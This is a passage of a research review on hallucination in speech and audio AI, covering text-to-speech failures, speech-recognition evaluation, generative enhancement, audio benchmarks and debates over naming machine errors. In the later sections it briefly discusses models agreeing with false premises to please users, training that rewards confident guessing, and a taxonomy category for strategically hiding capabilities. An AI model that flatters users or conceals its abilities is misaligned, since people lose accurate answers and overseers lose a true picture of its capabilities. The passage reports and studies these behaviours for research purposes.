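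In *Taming Long-form Text-to-Speech*, Wang, Durmuş and colleagues (2026) found that the focus of some attention heads in two families of text-to-speech models moves steadily through the script when the speech is accurate. The focus jumps past part of the script during a skip and stops advancing during a hallucination. The team counts a skip only if at least 10 consecutive words are missing, and a hallucination only if a run of at least 20 words is wrong or added.

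Qwen3-TTS read 144 scripts based on customer-service calls, ten times each with different random choices. The speech was transcribed to calculate the word error rate (WER). The table gives the average WER and the average for the worst of each script's ten readings. The last two columns show the average for the worst readings with two remedies.

| Words in script | Mean WER | Worst of ten | Worst, attention always restricted | Worst, failed passages redone |
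|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 500 | 2.7% | 5.4% | 6.0% | 5.4% |
| 500–1,000 | 3.5% | 6.5% | 9.3% | 3.9% |
| 1,000–1,500 | 4.2% | 11.2% | 6.0% | 3.3% |
| Over 1,500 | 16.6% | 35.2% | 11.5% | 3.4% |

The first remedy forces the relevant heads to move through the script in order. It greatly reduces errors on the longest scripts, good evidence that losing the place causes many of them, but it disrupts some readings that were going well. The second remedy waits until the heads jump or stall, returns to the point where the failure began, and generates the passage again with the restriction on. It works better, though part of the gain may come from the new random choices. Even with this remedy, another model, VoxCPM2, still skipped or hallucinated in 57% of readings of scripts over 1,300 words, down from 70%.

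Text-to-speech models can fail even on short scripts. *Reliable Neural-Codec Text-to-Speech by ASR Self-Verification and Distillation* (Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi, 2026) tested four models on audiobook sentences and counted an output as a failure if it had almost no speech or a word error rate above 50%. The failure rate ranged from 0.8% for Orpheus-3B to 10.8% for Llasa-3B, although a tight length limit may have cut some of Llasa's sentences short. When a speech recogniser chose the better of two versions of each sentence, three of the four models had no failures left, so most of the failures were due to chance. The same recogniser also scored the chosen versions, so this result may be too favourable.

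Repeated words cause a more persistent problem. *Repetition, Not Length* compares sentences that repeat one word many times in a row with sentences of the same length that use varied words instead. With six or more repetitions, six TTS models produced the right number of words in only 18.2% of cases, compared with 94.3% for the varied sentences, so length alone can't explain the errors.

Predicting one token at a time can't fully explain the errors on repetitive sentences. F5-TTS, which doesn't generate speech this way, got 25.6% of the repetitive sentences right and 85.6% of the varied ones. VITS, which assigns a separate duration to each piece of text, did slightly better on the repetitive sentences (65.6%) than on the varied ones (58.9%). Explicit durations may help a model keep count, but a comparison of two models can't establish this.

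#### When the sample transcript is wrong

Some text-to-speech (TTS) models can copy a voice from a short sample. Qwen3-TTS is given the sample and its transcript, then continues in the same voice with a new script. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Baroudi, Labrak and colleagues (2026) replaced one word in these transcripts with an unrelated one. The share of outputs flagged as hallucinations rose from 1.1% to 14.4%, and it reached 65% when the transcript had only three words. The unrelated word was spoken in 7.0% of outputs, usually near the beginning, although it was not in the script.

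The flag depends only on timing. It marks speech that takes more than a second per word or lasts over 50% longer than the real recording. When two of the researchers listened to 100 flagged and 100 unflagged outputs, they found hallucinations in 54 and 3 of them, respectively. Baroudi and colleagues conclude that the flagged rates are too high. But unflagged outputs are far more common, so even a 3% miss rate among them matters:

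true rate ≈ 0.54 × flagged share + 0.03 × unflagged share

This gives hallucination rates of about 3.6% with correct transcripts and 10.3% with the wrong word. If the listening results apply to both conditions, hallucinations were about three times as common with the wrong word, not thirteen times. The estimate is rough because it depends on only three missed cases.

#### Uncertainty as a warning sign

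Liu and colleagues tested whether the probabilities CosyVoice 2 gives to possible next tokens could signal failure. On 200 difficult Chinese scripts, the character error rate tended to be higher when the model spread its probability more widely across tokens (a correlation of 0.64). They then trained the model to prefer token sequences it already gave a high probability. This cut the character error rate on the full set of difficult scripts from 13.72% to 6.53% with ordinary random sampling.

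Short sequences tend to have a higher total probability, and some versions of the model learned from this training to stop speaking early. The team had to adjust the training to prevent this. Their measure counts mispronunciations as well as invented words, so the improvement doesn't show how many invented words disappeared.

### What round-trip transcription can miss or add

Most text-to-speech error rates come from round-trip transcription, which compares the script with a speech recogniser's transcript of the synthetic speech. A mismatch may be an error by either system, and a match doesn't prove that the speech was correct, because the recogniser may have output likely words instead of the ones spoken.

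*ASR-Roundtrip Evaluation Can Mask Context- and Convention-Dependent Reading Errors in Chinese News* examines 110 passages selected as likely to cause misreadings. Listeners heard misreadings in 55 of them, but only nine showed up in the transcripts. The 46 that did not show up include a snooker score, 13-11, whose hyphen the voice read as if it marked a range. The selection makes these results a poor estimate of the usual rate.

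When the team cut out the misread words and transcribed them separately, 18 of the 46 mistakes showed up in the transcripts. This supports the view that the surrounding words had influenced the original transcripts. The choice of recogniser also mattered. On 97 recordings with hidden mistakes from two TTS systems, Qwen3-ASR wrote the expected text for 40, while Paraformer did so for two.

The recogniser's own errors can also make correct speech look wrong. In *Measuring the Verifier's Floor*, Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues (2026) ran the recogniser OWSM on people reading aloud. It missed 1.5% of common words and 32.9% of very rare ones (those that occur less than about once in three million words). When a synthetic voice read "stile", OWSM wrote "style", which sounds the same.

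To reduce such false alarms, the team added two other recognisers and counted a word as a TTS error only if no recogniser transcribed it correctly in any of the eight generated versions of its sentence. For F5-TTS, the error rate on very rare words fell from 10.1% to 3.4%. However, accepting a correct word from any version also gives the voice more chances to pass. Rare words still seem harder, since there were no errors among 7,889 common words under the same rule. Some of the remaining errors may be spelling variants.

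These results weaken Asaria and colleagues' conclusion that the TTS model has a genuine limit with rare words such as "otorhinolaryngologist". In their tests, only 2 of 10 scripts with such words produced an accurate reading within three attempts, but the researchers didn't check whether their recogniser could transcribe the same words from a human voice.

A stronger speech recogniser can be less useful for detecting nonsense speech. In *Are These Even Words?*, de Oliveira, Peer and colleagues (2025) tried to detect such speech without knowing the intended words, by transcribing it and measuring how improbable the text was. For speech generated from silent videos, they compared this score with the errors people made when transcribing the speech. The correlation was 0.59 with the older recogniser QuartzNet and 0.50 with the stronger Parakeet. On noisy recordings, where they compared the score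 with errors in individual speech sounds, the correlations were 0.45 and 0.14. They attribute this to Parakeet's tendency to produce coherent text even from poor audio.

#### Counting sounds instead of words

Phoneme edit distance avoids some of these problems. A phoneme is a speech sound that can distinguish one word from another, such as the first sound in "pills" or "bills". The distance is the smallest number of phoneme substitutions, deletions and insertions needed to turn one sequence into the other. The phoneme error rate (PER) has the same formula as WER, with phonemes in place of words.

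"Pills" has four phonemes, and changing the first one gives "bills", so the distance is 1 and the PER is 1/4. The WER is the same for all the pairs below.

| Intended word | Word in the output | Phonemes | Word errors | PER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| stile | style | s-t-aɪ-l → s-t-aɪ-l | 1 | 0/4 = 0 |
| pills | bills | p-ɪ-l-z → b-ɪ-l-z | 1 | 1/4 = 0.25 |
| can | can't | k-æ-n → k-æ-n-t | 1 | 1/3 = 0.33 |
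| pills | drops | p-ɪ-l-z → d-r-ɒ-p-s | 1 | 5/4 = 1.25 |

PER is correctly not affected by the spelling of "stile", and it distinguishes a similar-sounding word from an unrelated one. But it doesn't measure meaning. "Can't" sounds close to "can", yet swapping them reverses the meaning of the sentence. PER's advantage also depends on getting the phonemes directly from the audio. If software derives them from an ordinary transcript, the language prior may already have changed the words.

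### Clean recordings with changed words

Traditional neural speech enhancement learns to estimate the original signal from a noisy one. When noise completely covers a sound, the result is often muffled or distorted. A generative system also learns what clean speech normally sounds like, so it can fill the gap with a plausible sound.

If noise from a passing lorry masks the first consonant of "pills", "bills" may fit the recording just as well. Which word the system produces then depends on its prior, as it does in a recogniser. If it produces "bills", the listener hears a clear word with no sign that the consonant was missing from the recording.

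In *PASE*, Rong, Hu and colleagues (2025) distinguish linguistic hallucinations, which change the words, from acoustic hallucinations, which change the speaker's voice. They tested several systems on 1,000 audiobook recordings with added noise and echo. The table includes UTMOS, an automatic estimate of how natural speech sounds, and phoneme similarity, which is 1 when two phoneme sequences are identical.

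| Recording | UTMOS | Phoneme similarity | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean original | 3.26 | 1.00 | 2.60% |
| Noisy input | 1.44 | 0.63 | 14.35% |
| TF-GridNet (not generative) | 2.62 | 0.90 | 9.93% |
| PASE | 3.09 | 0.93 | 7.49% |
| LLaSE-G1 | 3.17 | 0.71 | 36.58% |
| Adobe Enhance Speech V2 | 4.09 | 0.85 | 21.32% |

Adobe's enhanced speech scores higher for naturalness than the clean originals, but the word recogniser made more mistakes on it than on the noisy input. Measured by phoneme similarity, though, the enhanced speech is closer to the original than the noisy input is. The two measures may disagree because the word recogniser is less affected by noise and can use context. Whether enhancement has made the words less accurate therefore depends partly on the measure. *A Comparison of Generative and Discriminative Methods for Speech Enhancement* (Shetu, Habets and Brendel, 2026) uses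 both measures for this kind of comparison.

By both measures, PASE and TF-GridNet preserve the words best. But Rong and colleagues trained these two systems themselves and used the others as released, which may have given the first two an advantage. A high WER also doesn't show whether a system invented words or just distorted them.

A strong prior, or learned knowledge of how speech sounds fit together, can also reduce these errors. PASE builds on WavLM, a speech model that learned to predict hidden parts of recordings. When the team trained an early version without this previous learning, WER rose from 7.62% to 38.62%. The prior helps a system recover partly masked words, though it can't restore a sound that has left no trace. To preserve the voice, PASE also uses detailed acoustic features from an early layer of WavLM, which raised a measure of speaker similarity from 0.57 to 0.80.

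Written text can also guide enhancement. In an experiment in *AuraSE* (2026), the word error rate was 9.91% for the noisy input and 12.51% after enhancement without text. It fell to 8.81% when the system received a recogniser's transcript and to 7.69% with the correct transcript. The gap between the last two figures suggests that if the recogniser mishears a word, the enhanced voice may say the wrong word clearly.

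Speech compression can cause similar errors. At very low data rates, the compressed signal may not contain enough information to identify a phoneme. *From Hallucination to Articulation* (2026) describes how a generative decoder can then produce a clean phoneme that differs from the one spoken.

#### Why quality ratings miss the changes

Quality scores are a poor safeguard against false content because they mostly reflect how the speech sounds. *Confidence-based Filtering for Speech Dataset Curation with Generative Speech Enhancement* (2026) gives an example in which enhancement corrupted the words and added meaningless sounds to silent parts. The enhanced speech still scored 4.01 on UTMOS, an automatic quality measure, which put it in the top 39%. De Oliveira and colleagues generated complete gibberish that consistently scored well on another automatic measure.

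Human ratings have the same weakness if listeners don't know what the speaker said. In the *Interspeech 2025 URGENT Speech Enhancement Challenge* (2025), listeners rated the overall quality of each clip without hearing the original. They preferred some generative systems to the best non-generative one, but couldn't penalise fluent speech with the wrong words. The *AuraSE* listeners could compare each result with the noisy input, and were told to treat changes of meaning or speaker as hallucinations. This test is fairer, but their single score also covered noise and distortion, so it doesn't give a hallucination rate.

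### Sounds and music made from instructions

If someone asks for "a dog barking twice, then a car horn", the generator has to invent the breed, the pitch of the horn and the noise of the street because the instructions don't specify them. If someone asks for a slow piano piece, it has to invent the melody. These inventions are not errors, since nobody presents them as a record of something that happened.

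The output is wrong if it departs from what the instructions specify. If a prompt asks for a dog to bark twice and then a horn to sound, errors include a missing horn, a horn that comes before the dog, and a third bark. In music, drums are an error if the user asked for none, and so is a sung line that isn't in the lyrics the user supplied. A missing sound is an omission, and an added line of lyrics is a hallucination.

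Extra sounds are harder to judge. Birdsong behind the barking dog may be reasonable, but a gunshot probably isn't, even though the instructions exclude neither.

*AudioX* (2025) introduces a test with 2,000 prompts, 500 each for the kinds of sound, their number, their order and their timing. An AI judge describes the generated audio without access to the prompt, and the evaluation then compares this description with the prompt. The order of sounds counts as correct only if it matches exactly. In *Audio-Oscar* (2026), the judge receives the prompt and a list of required sounds along with the audio, with instructions not to accept a sound just because it is on the list.

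Describing the audio first is safer because audio-language models often report absent sounds when a question assumes they are present. The judge can still make other mistakes, such as miscounting. The *Audio-Oscar* check also covers only the required sounds, so an unwanted gunshot would not lower the score.

The order of sounds needs a separate check because two recordings can contain the same sounds in different sequences. *T2A-Feedback* (2025) tests automatic scores on 450 recordings with two sounds and 200 with three. The researchers reversed the order in each description and checked whether a score still favoured the correct description. Their own score, which estimates when each sound starts and ends, favoured it more reliably than the other methods tested. *ELSA* (2026) matches individual sounds to the description but doesn't explicitly model their order. These studies help researchers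 choose a measure, but they don't show how often generators get the order wrong in ordinary use.

### A faithful voice reading false text

A factual error in generated speech can come from the script or from the TTS system. If a news script gives the wrong year for an election and the voice reads that year, the mistake is in the text, and better TTS would not fix it. If the script is right but the voice says another year, the mistake is in the rendering. Round-trip transcription, which transcribes the generated audio and compares it with the script, can detect rendering mistakes but not mistakes in the script, because the transcript would match the false script.

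Aristombayeva, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Speech*, created a benchmark for false content in spoken news. It has 12,013 samples in English, Russian and Kazakh: 3,712 original articles and 8,301 versions that language models altered. The alterations are of three types:

- A contradiction conflicts with a fact in the original article.
- A fabrication adds a plausible detail that the article doesn't support.
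- A context inconsistency distorts the meaning or emphasis without an explicit factual error.

Each type has mild, moderate and severe versions. Every sample exists as text, as speech generated from that text, and as a transcript of the speech. Detectors had to classify a sample as original or altered without access to the source article or any other evidence.

The table gives results for mDeBERTa, a text classifier the team trained on the benchmark. Its score is the average of the F1 scores for original and altered articles.

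| Language | WER of transcripts | F1 on original text | F1 on transcripts |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 7.3% | 84.3% | 84.1% |
| Russian | 9.1% | 84.1% | 82.7% |
| Kazakh | 34.0% | 89.3% | 87.4% |

Losses were larger when transcription was worse, but they were still small. Identifying the type of alteration was much harder, with F1 scores between 56% and 68%.

The Kazakh samples can also combine faults in the text with faults in the voice. A native speaker checked 120 recordings and found major differences from the script in 38.3% and minor ones in the rest. In one case, the synthetic voice turned the city name Oskemen into "Askemin". The labels depend only on the script, so an article can count as unaltered even if the recording contains a wrong name.

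#### Audio against transcripts

The team also tested audio-language models without training them for the task. For Kazakh, Qwen2.5-Omni was right for 83.4% of the audio samples but only 27.9% of the transcripts. This difference comes from the choice of samples rather than an advantage of audio. The model almost always answered that an article was unaltered, which was true of about 85% of the audio samples it received and 28% of the transcripts.

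The recordings were also long, with a median of 96 seconds, and some models may have processed only the beginning. Aristombayeva and colleagues therefore chose not to compare results from audio with results from transcripts. Of the five models they tested on transcripts, only Gemma-3n did better than always giving the most common answer, with F1 scores of 58% to 63%. They had not kept its responses to audio.

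#### Falsehood or machine style

Even the good results from trained classifiers call for caution, because people wrote all the original articles in the benchmark and language models wrote all the altered ones. A classifier can therefore succeed by recognising machine-written text. To test this, the team had a language model rewrite truthful Russian articles without changing the facts. The table shows how often two classifiers labelled each kind of text as altered.

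| Text | ReMBERT | mDeBERTa |
|---|---|---|
| True, written by people | 35.2% | 22.1% |
| True, rewritten by a language model | 100% | 58.6% |
| False, written by people | 100% | 96.2% |
| False, written by a language model | 98.6% | 89.3% |

ReMBERT rejected every truthful article that a language model had rewritten, so it would be useless for checking machine-written news. mDeBERTa depended less on style but still rejected more than half of these articles. Both classifiers rejected nearly all the false articles written by people, which came from a fact-checking organisation. This suggests they had learned something beyond machine style, though false stories that circulate online may also differ from professional news in tone and subject. Without outside evidence, a classifier has little basis for rejecting a calm, well-written article in which only the year is wrong.

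## Hallucination, confabulation and general accounts of machine failure

Researchers who agree that an output is unsupported may still disagree about what to call it. Some object that "hallucination" means a false perception, while a language model perceives nothing. Their alternatives include "confabulation", from psychiatry, and "bullshit", in a technical sense from philosophy. The choice has practical consequences because each word suggests a cause. "Hallucination" suggests a problem in how the system processes its input, while "confabulation" suggests a gap in what it has stored. Audio models are a good test of these words because, unlike text models, they take in a physical signal.

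### The case against each word

Pantsar and Fabry (2024), in *How Not to Talk about Chatbot Mistakes*, reject all three words. They treat the words as metaphors, which explain something unfamiliar by matching its parts to those of something more familiar. A metaphor fails if the two things are too different, if nobody can match their parts sensibly, or if the supposedly familiar thing is itself unclear.

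In their view, "hallucination" fails in all these ways. Hallucinations are commonly defined as "perceptual experiences that lack a sensory stimulus", but accounts otherwise differ between disciplines and cultures. Such experiences require conscious perception, and there is no evidence that chatbots have it. Hallucinations also occur during perception, while a chatbot's answer comes from language production, which cognitive scientists usually treat as a kind of action.

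The technology journalist Benj Edwards prefers the term "confabulation". People's brains may fill gaps in their memories without intending to deceive, and a chatbot similarly fills gaps in its data with plausible words. Pantsar and Fabry reply that confabulation in this sense means seeming to remember an event from one's own past, and that a chatbot has no such past. People also confabulate to make sense of themselves and their experiences, and there is no evidence that chatbots do this.

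Hicks and colleagues take the word "bullshit" from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who distinguished bullshitters, who are indifferent to the truth, from liars, who care about it enough to hide it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT isn't hallucinating, it's spreading soft bullshit* explains that Hicks and colleagues distinguish "hard" bullshit, which involves an intention to deceive the audience about the speaker's aims, from "soft" bullshit, which doesn't. They conclude that ChatGPT produces at least the soft kind. Pantsar and Fabry object that even soft bullshit presupposes a speaker with an agenda.

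That objection is not decisive, because the definition of soft bullshit only rules out an intention that a program without an agenda doesn't have. A bigger problem is that indifference to truth doesn't separate errors from correct output. If Whisper is indifferent to truth when it transcribes jackhammer noise as "thank you", it is equally indifferent when it correctly transcribes someone saying "thank you". The term may describe the system, but it doesn't help readers identify which parts of a transcript to distrust.

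Pantsar and Fabry suggest plain terms such as "factually incorrect", "inaccurate" or "wrong". These work for a chatbot that gets a date wrong, but they don't capture distinctions that matter in audio. A recogniser is inaccurate both when it writes "bills" for "pills" and when it transcribes silence as a sentence, but the two errors have different causes and remedies. Unsupported output can also be correct. When the Hume AI team silenced spoken numbers in audiobook recordings, some recognisers still wrote the correct numbers.

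Their paper deals with text, but they say its arguments also apply to models that process images and sound. The argument about consciousness does apply. The argument about perception and production is weaker for speech recognition, because a recogniser's only task is to report what a signal contains.

### Why speech recognition may be different

In a 2026 article in *NPP–Digital Psychiatry and Neuroscience*, de Boer and colleagues argue that errors in speech recognition are functionally closer to hallucination than to confabulation, because they arise while the software is processing an input signal. They compare these errors with the voices that some people hear, since both can arise when the signal is weak, be repetitive and have threatening content. They accept that the underlying mechanisms differ.

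The comparison with human hallucination is strongest for weak signals. Psychiatric researchers sometimes play white noise to people and ask whether they hear speech in it. *Speech Illusions in People at Clinical High Risk for Psychosis* reports that high-risk participants who heard speech but were uncertain about its emotional tone were less likely to recover (an odds ratio of 7.72). Researchers test Whisper on noise in almost the same way, by giving it audio without speech and counting how often it produces words.

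However, the result may not be as predictive for recognisers. Transducers hallucinate less than Whisper on noise, but the transducer Parakeet hallucinated more often than Whisper large-v3 on the business calls in *HALAS*. Even if the choice of recordings favoured Whisper, a low hallucination rate on noise does not guarantee a low rate on unclear speech.

Repetition is a weaker parallel because a recogniser's loops have a known mechanism, in which each copy of a phrase makes the next more likely. Explaining repetitive voices the same way would require evidence of a similar process in people, beyond the resemblance between the outputs.

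The evidence on threatening content is mixed. *Negative content in auditory verbal hallucinations* (De Boer, Corona Hernández and colleagues, 2022) used language-processing software to analyse what voices said to people. The voices patients heard used more negative language than the voices heard by people without a clinical disorder. More negative language was also associated with greater disruption to the person's life.

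Whisper can also produce violent text, which Koenecke and colleagues found in 19% of the transcriptions that contained hallucinations. But the phrases it produces most often from noise are polite, such as "thank you" and "thanks for watching". Violent hallucinations matter because they could cause harm, though they aren't typical of Whisper's errors. We also have no reason to attribute them to distress, since the stories and videos used to train a model contain plenty of violent text.

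The functional argument can hold without all of these parallels, as long as the sound helps produce the false words. There is good evidence that it does, since changing the length of a noise usually changed Whisper's invented text. But the argument can't establish that the model has anything like the experience of hearing a voice.

### Three cases

One way to distinguish hallucination from confabulation is to change the sound and see whether the false output disappears. If it does, the error resembles a hallucination. If the model makes the same claim whatever the sound, because it lacks a fact or because the question prompts an answer, the error is closer to a confabulation.

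Whisper outputs "thank you for watching" when nobody is speaking. Removing silence before transcription prevents most of this text, so the error depends on the input. Because a transcript presents its words as speech in the recording, the error looks like a report of a sound that was not there.

"Hallucination" is a reasonable name for what appears in the transcript, but it is misleading if it suggests that Whisper's encoder must have mistaken silence for speech. The model's internal activity differs between speech and non-speech, so it represents some of the information needed to tell them apart, yet it still writes words. When a recording is purely silent, there is no sound to misinterpret, and the wording comes from the model's language prior, which resembles the gap-filling that Edwards describes.

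Gemini 3 Pro correctly denied that seagulls were audible in a recording of waves, but described their distance when a question about the same recording assumed they were there. The change in the question must have caused the false claim. This is closer to confabulation, although the model had no gap to fill, because it had just given the right answer, and it may only have accepted the question's premise.

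Other reports of absent sounds do depend on the audio. For example, Audio Flamingo 3 stopped mentioning a nonexistent goat when Sun and colleagues silenced part of the clip. The sentence "There is a goat" therefore doesn't show by itself which kind of error the model made.

Soi and colleagues give the example of a model falsely claiming that the song in a recording won an award. A recording doesn't contain the awards a song later receives, so better audio processing could not supply the missing fact. Of the psychiatric terms, "confabulation" fits best, provided it means filling a gap in stored facts rather than misremembering a personal past.

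#### When both kinds of error meet

A model that processes sound and also draws on stored facts can make both kinds of error, even in one sentence. For example, it may call a piano piece a violin sonata and credit it with an award that no such sonata won. The errors can also combine in a way that neither term captures, as may happen when a user plays a song and asks which award it won.

| Song the model identifies | Award it gives | What went wrong |
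|---|---|---|
| The right one | An invented one | Stored knowledge |
| A different song | One that the other song really won | Identification of the sound |
| A different song | An invented one | Both |

In the second row, the model recalls an accurate fact about the wrong song. The answer looks like an invented award, so a benchmark might class it as a knowledge hallucination, although the error began when the model misidentified the recording. Asking the model to name the song first would help distinguish misidentification from a gap in knowledge, as would giving it the correct title in text without the recording. If it gives the right award when given the title, the problem was probably identification.

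### Categories from text models

Researchers who study text models often divide hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, describes intrinsic hallucinations as contradicting the user's prompt and extrinsic ones as contradicting the training data or external reality. If the recording counts as part of the prompt, transcribing a jackhammer as "thank you" is an intrinsic hallucination and the invented award is an extrinsic one. The distinction between faithfulness and factuality gives nearly the same result, since the transcript is unfaithful and the award is nonfactual.

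These categories identify the evidence needed to check a claim, but they don't clearly apply when parts of a prompt conflict. The question about the seagulls' distance implies that there are seagulls, but the recording contains none. An answer that describes their distance is consistent with the text of the prompt but contradicts the audio. The answer is intrinsic only if the recording takes priority over the text, and a scheme designed for text has no rule for deciding which takes priority.

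The categories also don't separate mishearing from invention. Transcribing "white lice" as "white rice" is a mishearing and transcribing "oh my god" as "thank you" is an invention, but both contradict the recording. A caption can also add a detail that the sound neither supports nor excludes, such as that a barking dog is brown. A definition based on support handles such additions better than one based on contradiction. Neither pair of categories helps predict when errors will occur, because both only describe how an output relates to its evidence.

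### Guessing as a statistical result

Kalai and colleagues explain hallucinations rather than classify them. They use the word "hallucination" for plausible falsehoods, while noting that these differ fundamentally from human perceptual experience. They argue that ordinary training on text produces some errors even if every training example is true, and that later scoring then rewards models for guessing when they are uncertain.

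#### Why training produces errors

The first part compares writing an answer with the simpler task of judging whether a given answer is valid. Any language model can act as such a judge. One calls an answer valid if the model gives it a probability above a certain threshold, and false otherwise. If this judge often confuses valid answers with false ones, the model must also generate false ones:

err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − v/e − δ

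Here err is the probability that the model generates an error. The term err_iiv (for "is it valid") is the judge's error rate on an equal mixture of valid answers and random false ones. The largest number of valid answers to any question is v, and the smallest number of false ones is e. Finally, δ measures miscalibration, meaning how far the model's probabilities differ overall from the frequencies in its training data.

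A question about someone's birthday has two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 false ones, so v/e, the ratio of valid to false answers, is about 0.005. If the judge is wrong 20% of the time and δ is zero, the model gives a false date at least 39% of the time.

Birthdays are hard because no pattern connects a name with a date. For such arbitrary facts, the paper derives a lower bound on the hallucination rate from the singleton rate, the share of training examples whose fact appears only once. If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, one should expect a model to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthday facts after this stage of training.

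The invented award fits this account well. Facts about famous songs appear many times in training text, while an obscure song's awards may appear once or not at all. If the account is right, a model should invent more facts about obscure songs, even if it identifies every song correctly. Questions about who recorded a clip of breaking glass are a more extreme case, because the answer may not appear in any training text.

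The singleton rate doesn't apply to transcription in the same way. Almost every recording a user supplies is new, but recognisers transcribe most clear speech correctly because the relation between sounds and words follows patterns that a model can learn. Errors in transcripts and descriptions fit better with other factors on the paper's list:

- A poor model may be unable to represent what the task requires. When asked how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten trials, while a reasoning model that spelled out the letters counted one. Qwen2-Audio's report of six rings from a bell that rang twice may be a similar failure. The false reports that LISTEN reduced by training only an adapter also point to a poor model.
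- Distribution shift means that the input differs from the training data. Atwany and colleagues found that hallucinations increased as recordings became less like audiobooks.
- Faulty training data can teach a model to repeat errors. This is the likely source of Whisper's subtitle credits over silence.

The formula does not cover the last factor, faulty training data, because it assumes error-free data. Kalai and colleagues note that faulty data should raise error rates further, but they do not analyze it formally. Their proofs therefore mostly do not apply to Whisper's best-known hallucinations.

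#### Whether errors are inevitable

The bound applies to base models, which have completed only the first stage of training. Kalai and colleagues point out that a simple system could avoid hallucinations by looking up a fixed set of answers, doing sums with a calculator and otherwise responding "I don't know". This is consistent with the bound because such a system would be badly calibrated, with a large δ.

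*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) contrasts this account with a more pessimistic proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination on all inputs. The two results define hallucination differently. Xu and colleagues count any mismatch between a model's output and the true answer, so "I don't know" would normally be a hallucination, though it isn't one under a definition based on support. A speech recogniser that marked every doubtful passage as inaudible could avoid inventing words, but its transcripts might have many gaps.

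#### How word error rate rewards a guess

The second part of the account is that tests reward guessing, because "I don't know" earns no more than a wrong answer. As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target, t, in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points, so answering has a positive expected score only if the model's chance of being right exceeds t. For a target of 0.75, the formula gives a penalty of 3 points, although the paper says 2. With a 3-point penalty, a model with a 60% chance of being right would lose 0.6 points on average by answering.

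Word error rate (WER) is not a right-or-wrong score, but it also rewards guessing within speech. Suppose there is a probability q that a speaker said one word in an unclear passage, and a probability p that the recogniser's guess is right if so. Leaving the word out costs one deletion if someone spoke. A guess costs one substitution if it is the wrong word, or one insertion if nobody spoke. Ignoring the neighbouring words, the expected numbers of errors are:

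leaving it out: q

guessing: q(1 − p) + (1 − q) = 1 − qp

| Passage | q | p | Errors if left out | Errors with a guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone certainly spoke | 1.0 | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.90 |
| Someone probably spoke | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.82 |
| Probably only noise | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.94 |
| Silence | 0 | – | 0 | 1.0 |

When someone has certainly spoken, even a guess with a 10% chance of being right gives a lower expected word error rate (WER) than leaving the word out. WER penalises text produced during silence only if the test recordings contain pauses. Developers who choose models by their WER on ordinary speech therefore have a reason to favour guessing in unclear passages, and they learn little about what happens when nobody speaks. A benchmark could correct the incentive to guess by penalising a passage marked as inaudible less than a wrong word.

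Human ratings can add to the pressure. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) explains that people often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that models trained on such preferences learn to sound certain. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* adds that people prefer answers that agree with them. This is a plausible explanation for the seagulls, because correcting a false premise means disagreeing with the user. It doesn't explain Whisper's errors, since Whisper learned from recordings paired with transcripts, not from human ratings.

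The account predicts that models will abstain more when the rules make abstaining worthwhile. Qwen2-Audio did so when Nesterenko and colleagues added a sentence allowing it to abstain, but in one test it then refused most of the answerable questions too. Better incentives therefore don't enable a model to tell which questions it can answer.

The account explains loops less well. Kalai and colleagues consider mainly plausible falsehoods and set nonsensical text aside, though they show that their main result can include it. A transcript that repeats "the 1st day of" until it reaches a length limit is not a good guess under any scoring rule. Explaining it requires knowing how the decoder uses its own previous text, which a general statistical argument leaves out.

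### A psychiatric manual for machines

Watson and Hessami (2025), in *Psychopathia Machinalis*, classify AI failures in the style of a psychiatric manual. They list 32 "dysfunctions" in seven groups, from failures of knowledge and reasoning to changes in a system's values, and give each a Latin name, typical symptoms, likely causes and a presumed level of risk. They chose the categories by reviewing research and public reports of strange AI behaviour. They stress that the psychiatric comparison is an analogy and do not claim that machines suffer from mental illness.

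The paper classifies what other researchers call hallucination as Synthetic Confabulation, the production of plausible falsehoods with high confidence. Its human counterpart is therefore a disorder of memory, and none of the paper's seven groups covers perception. Transcribing words from noise may best match Spurious Pattern Hyperconnection, in which a system finds meaning in random associations, but the paper describes this as inventing false causes and conspiracy-like stories.

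A loop could fit two categories. Recursive Curse Syndrome is a self-amplifying decline into chaotic output, and the paper's example includes endless repetition. Obsessive-Computational Disorder covers repetitive reasoning, such as ChatGPT apologising over and over. Recursive Curse Syndrome is a better match for Whisper because it describes how output can reinforce itself.

The next table applies the three general schemes to errors in audio. The classifications are interpretations, since none of the schemes was written for audio.

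| Error | Text categories | Statistical account | *Psychopathia Machinalis* |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thanks for watching" over silence | Intrinsic | Faulty data or distribution shift | Synthetic Confabulation |
| "White rice" for "white lice" | Intrinsic | Poor model or distribution shift | No clear category |
| One phrase repeated to the length limit | Intrinsic | Outside the main analysis | Recursive Curse Syndrome |
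| The distance of absent seagulls | Contradicts the audio, agrees with the question | Rewards for guessing or agreeing | Synthetic Confabulation or Parasitic Hyperempathy |
| An award the song never won | Extrinsic | Arbitrary fact | Synthetic Confabulation |
| "I have no access to the audio", when it does | Intrinsic | No clear place | Covert Capability Concealment |

The last two columns also differ in what they assume about the system. Parasitic Hyperempathy means putting a user's comfort ahead of accuracy, and Covert Capability Concealment means hiding an ability for strategic reasons. When Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly replied that it couldn't access a recording, nothing in the test suggested a strategic reason. A label can therefore fit the behaviour but imply a motive for which there is no evidence.

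#### How well people could apply the labels

Watson and Hessami tested their categories on 12 professional contacts. Each read 20 short descriptions of incidents and chose the best of three diagnoses. On average, 83.8% of the choices matched the most common answer for that incident. Two participants who described themselves as experts had a Cohen's kappa of 0.70.

The 83.8% should be compared with about 48%, the average share of votes that the most popular answer would get if 12 people chose at random among three options. The participants' result was much higher, but the descriptions often gave the answer away. One described a chatbot with "a fragmented sense of self", and one of the answer options was "fragmented sense of identity". Agreement on such items shows that people can match similar phrases, but it is weaker evidence that they would classify raw behaviour in the same way.

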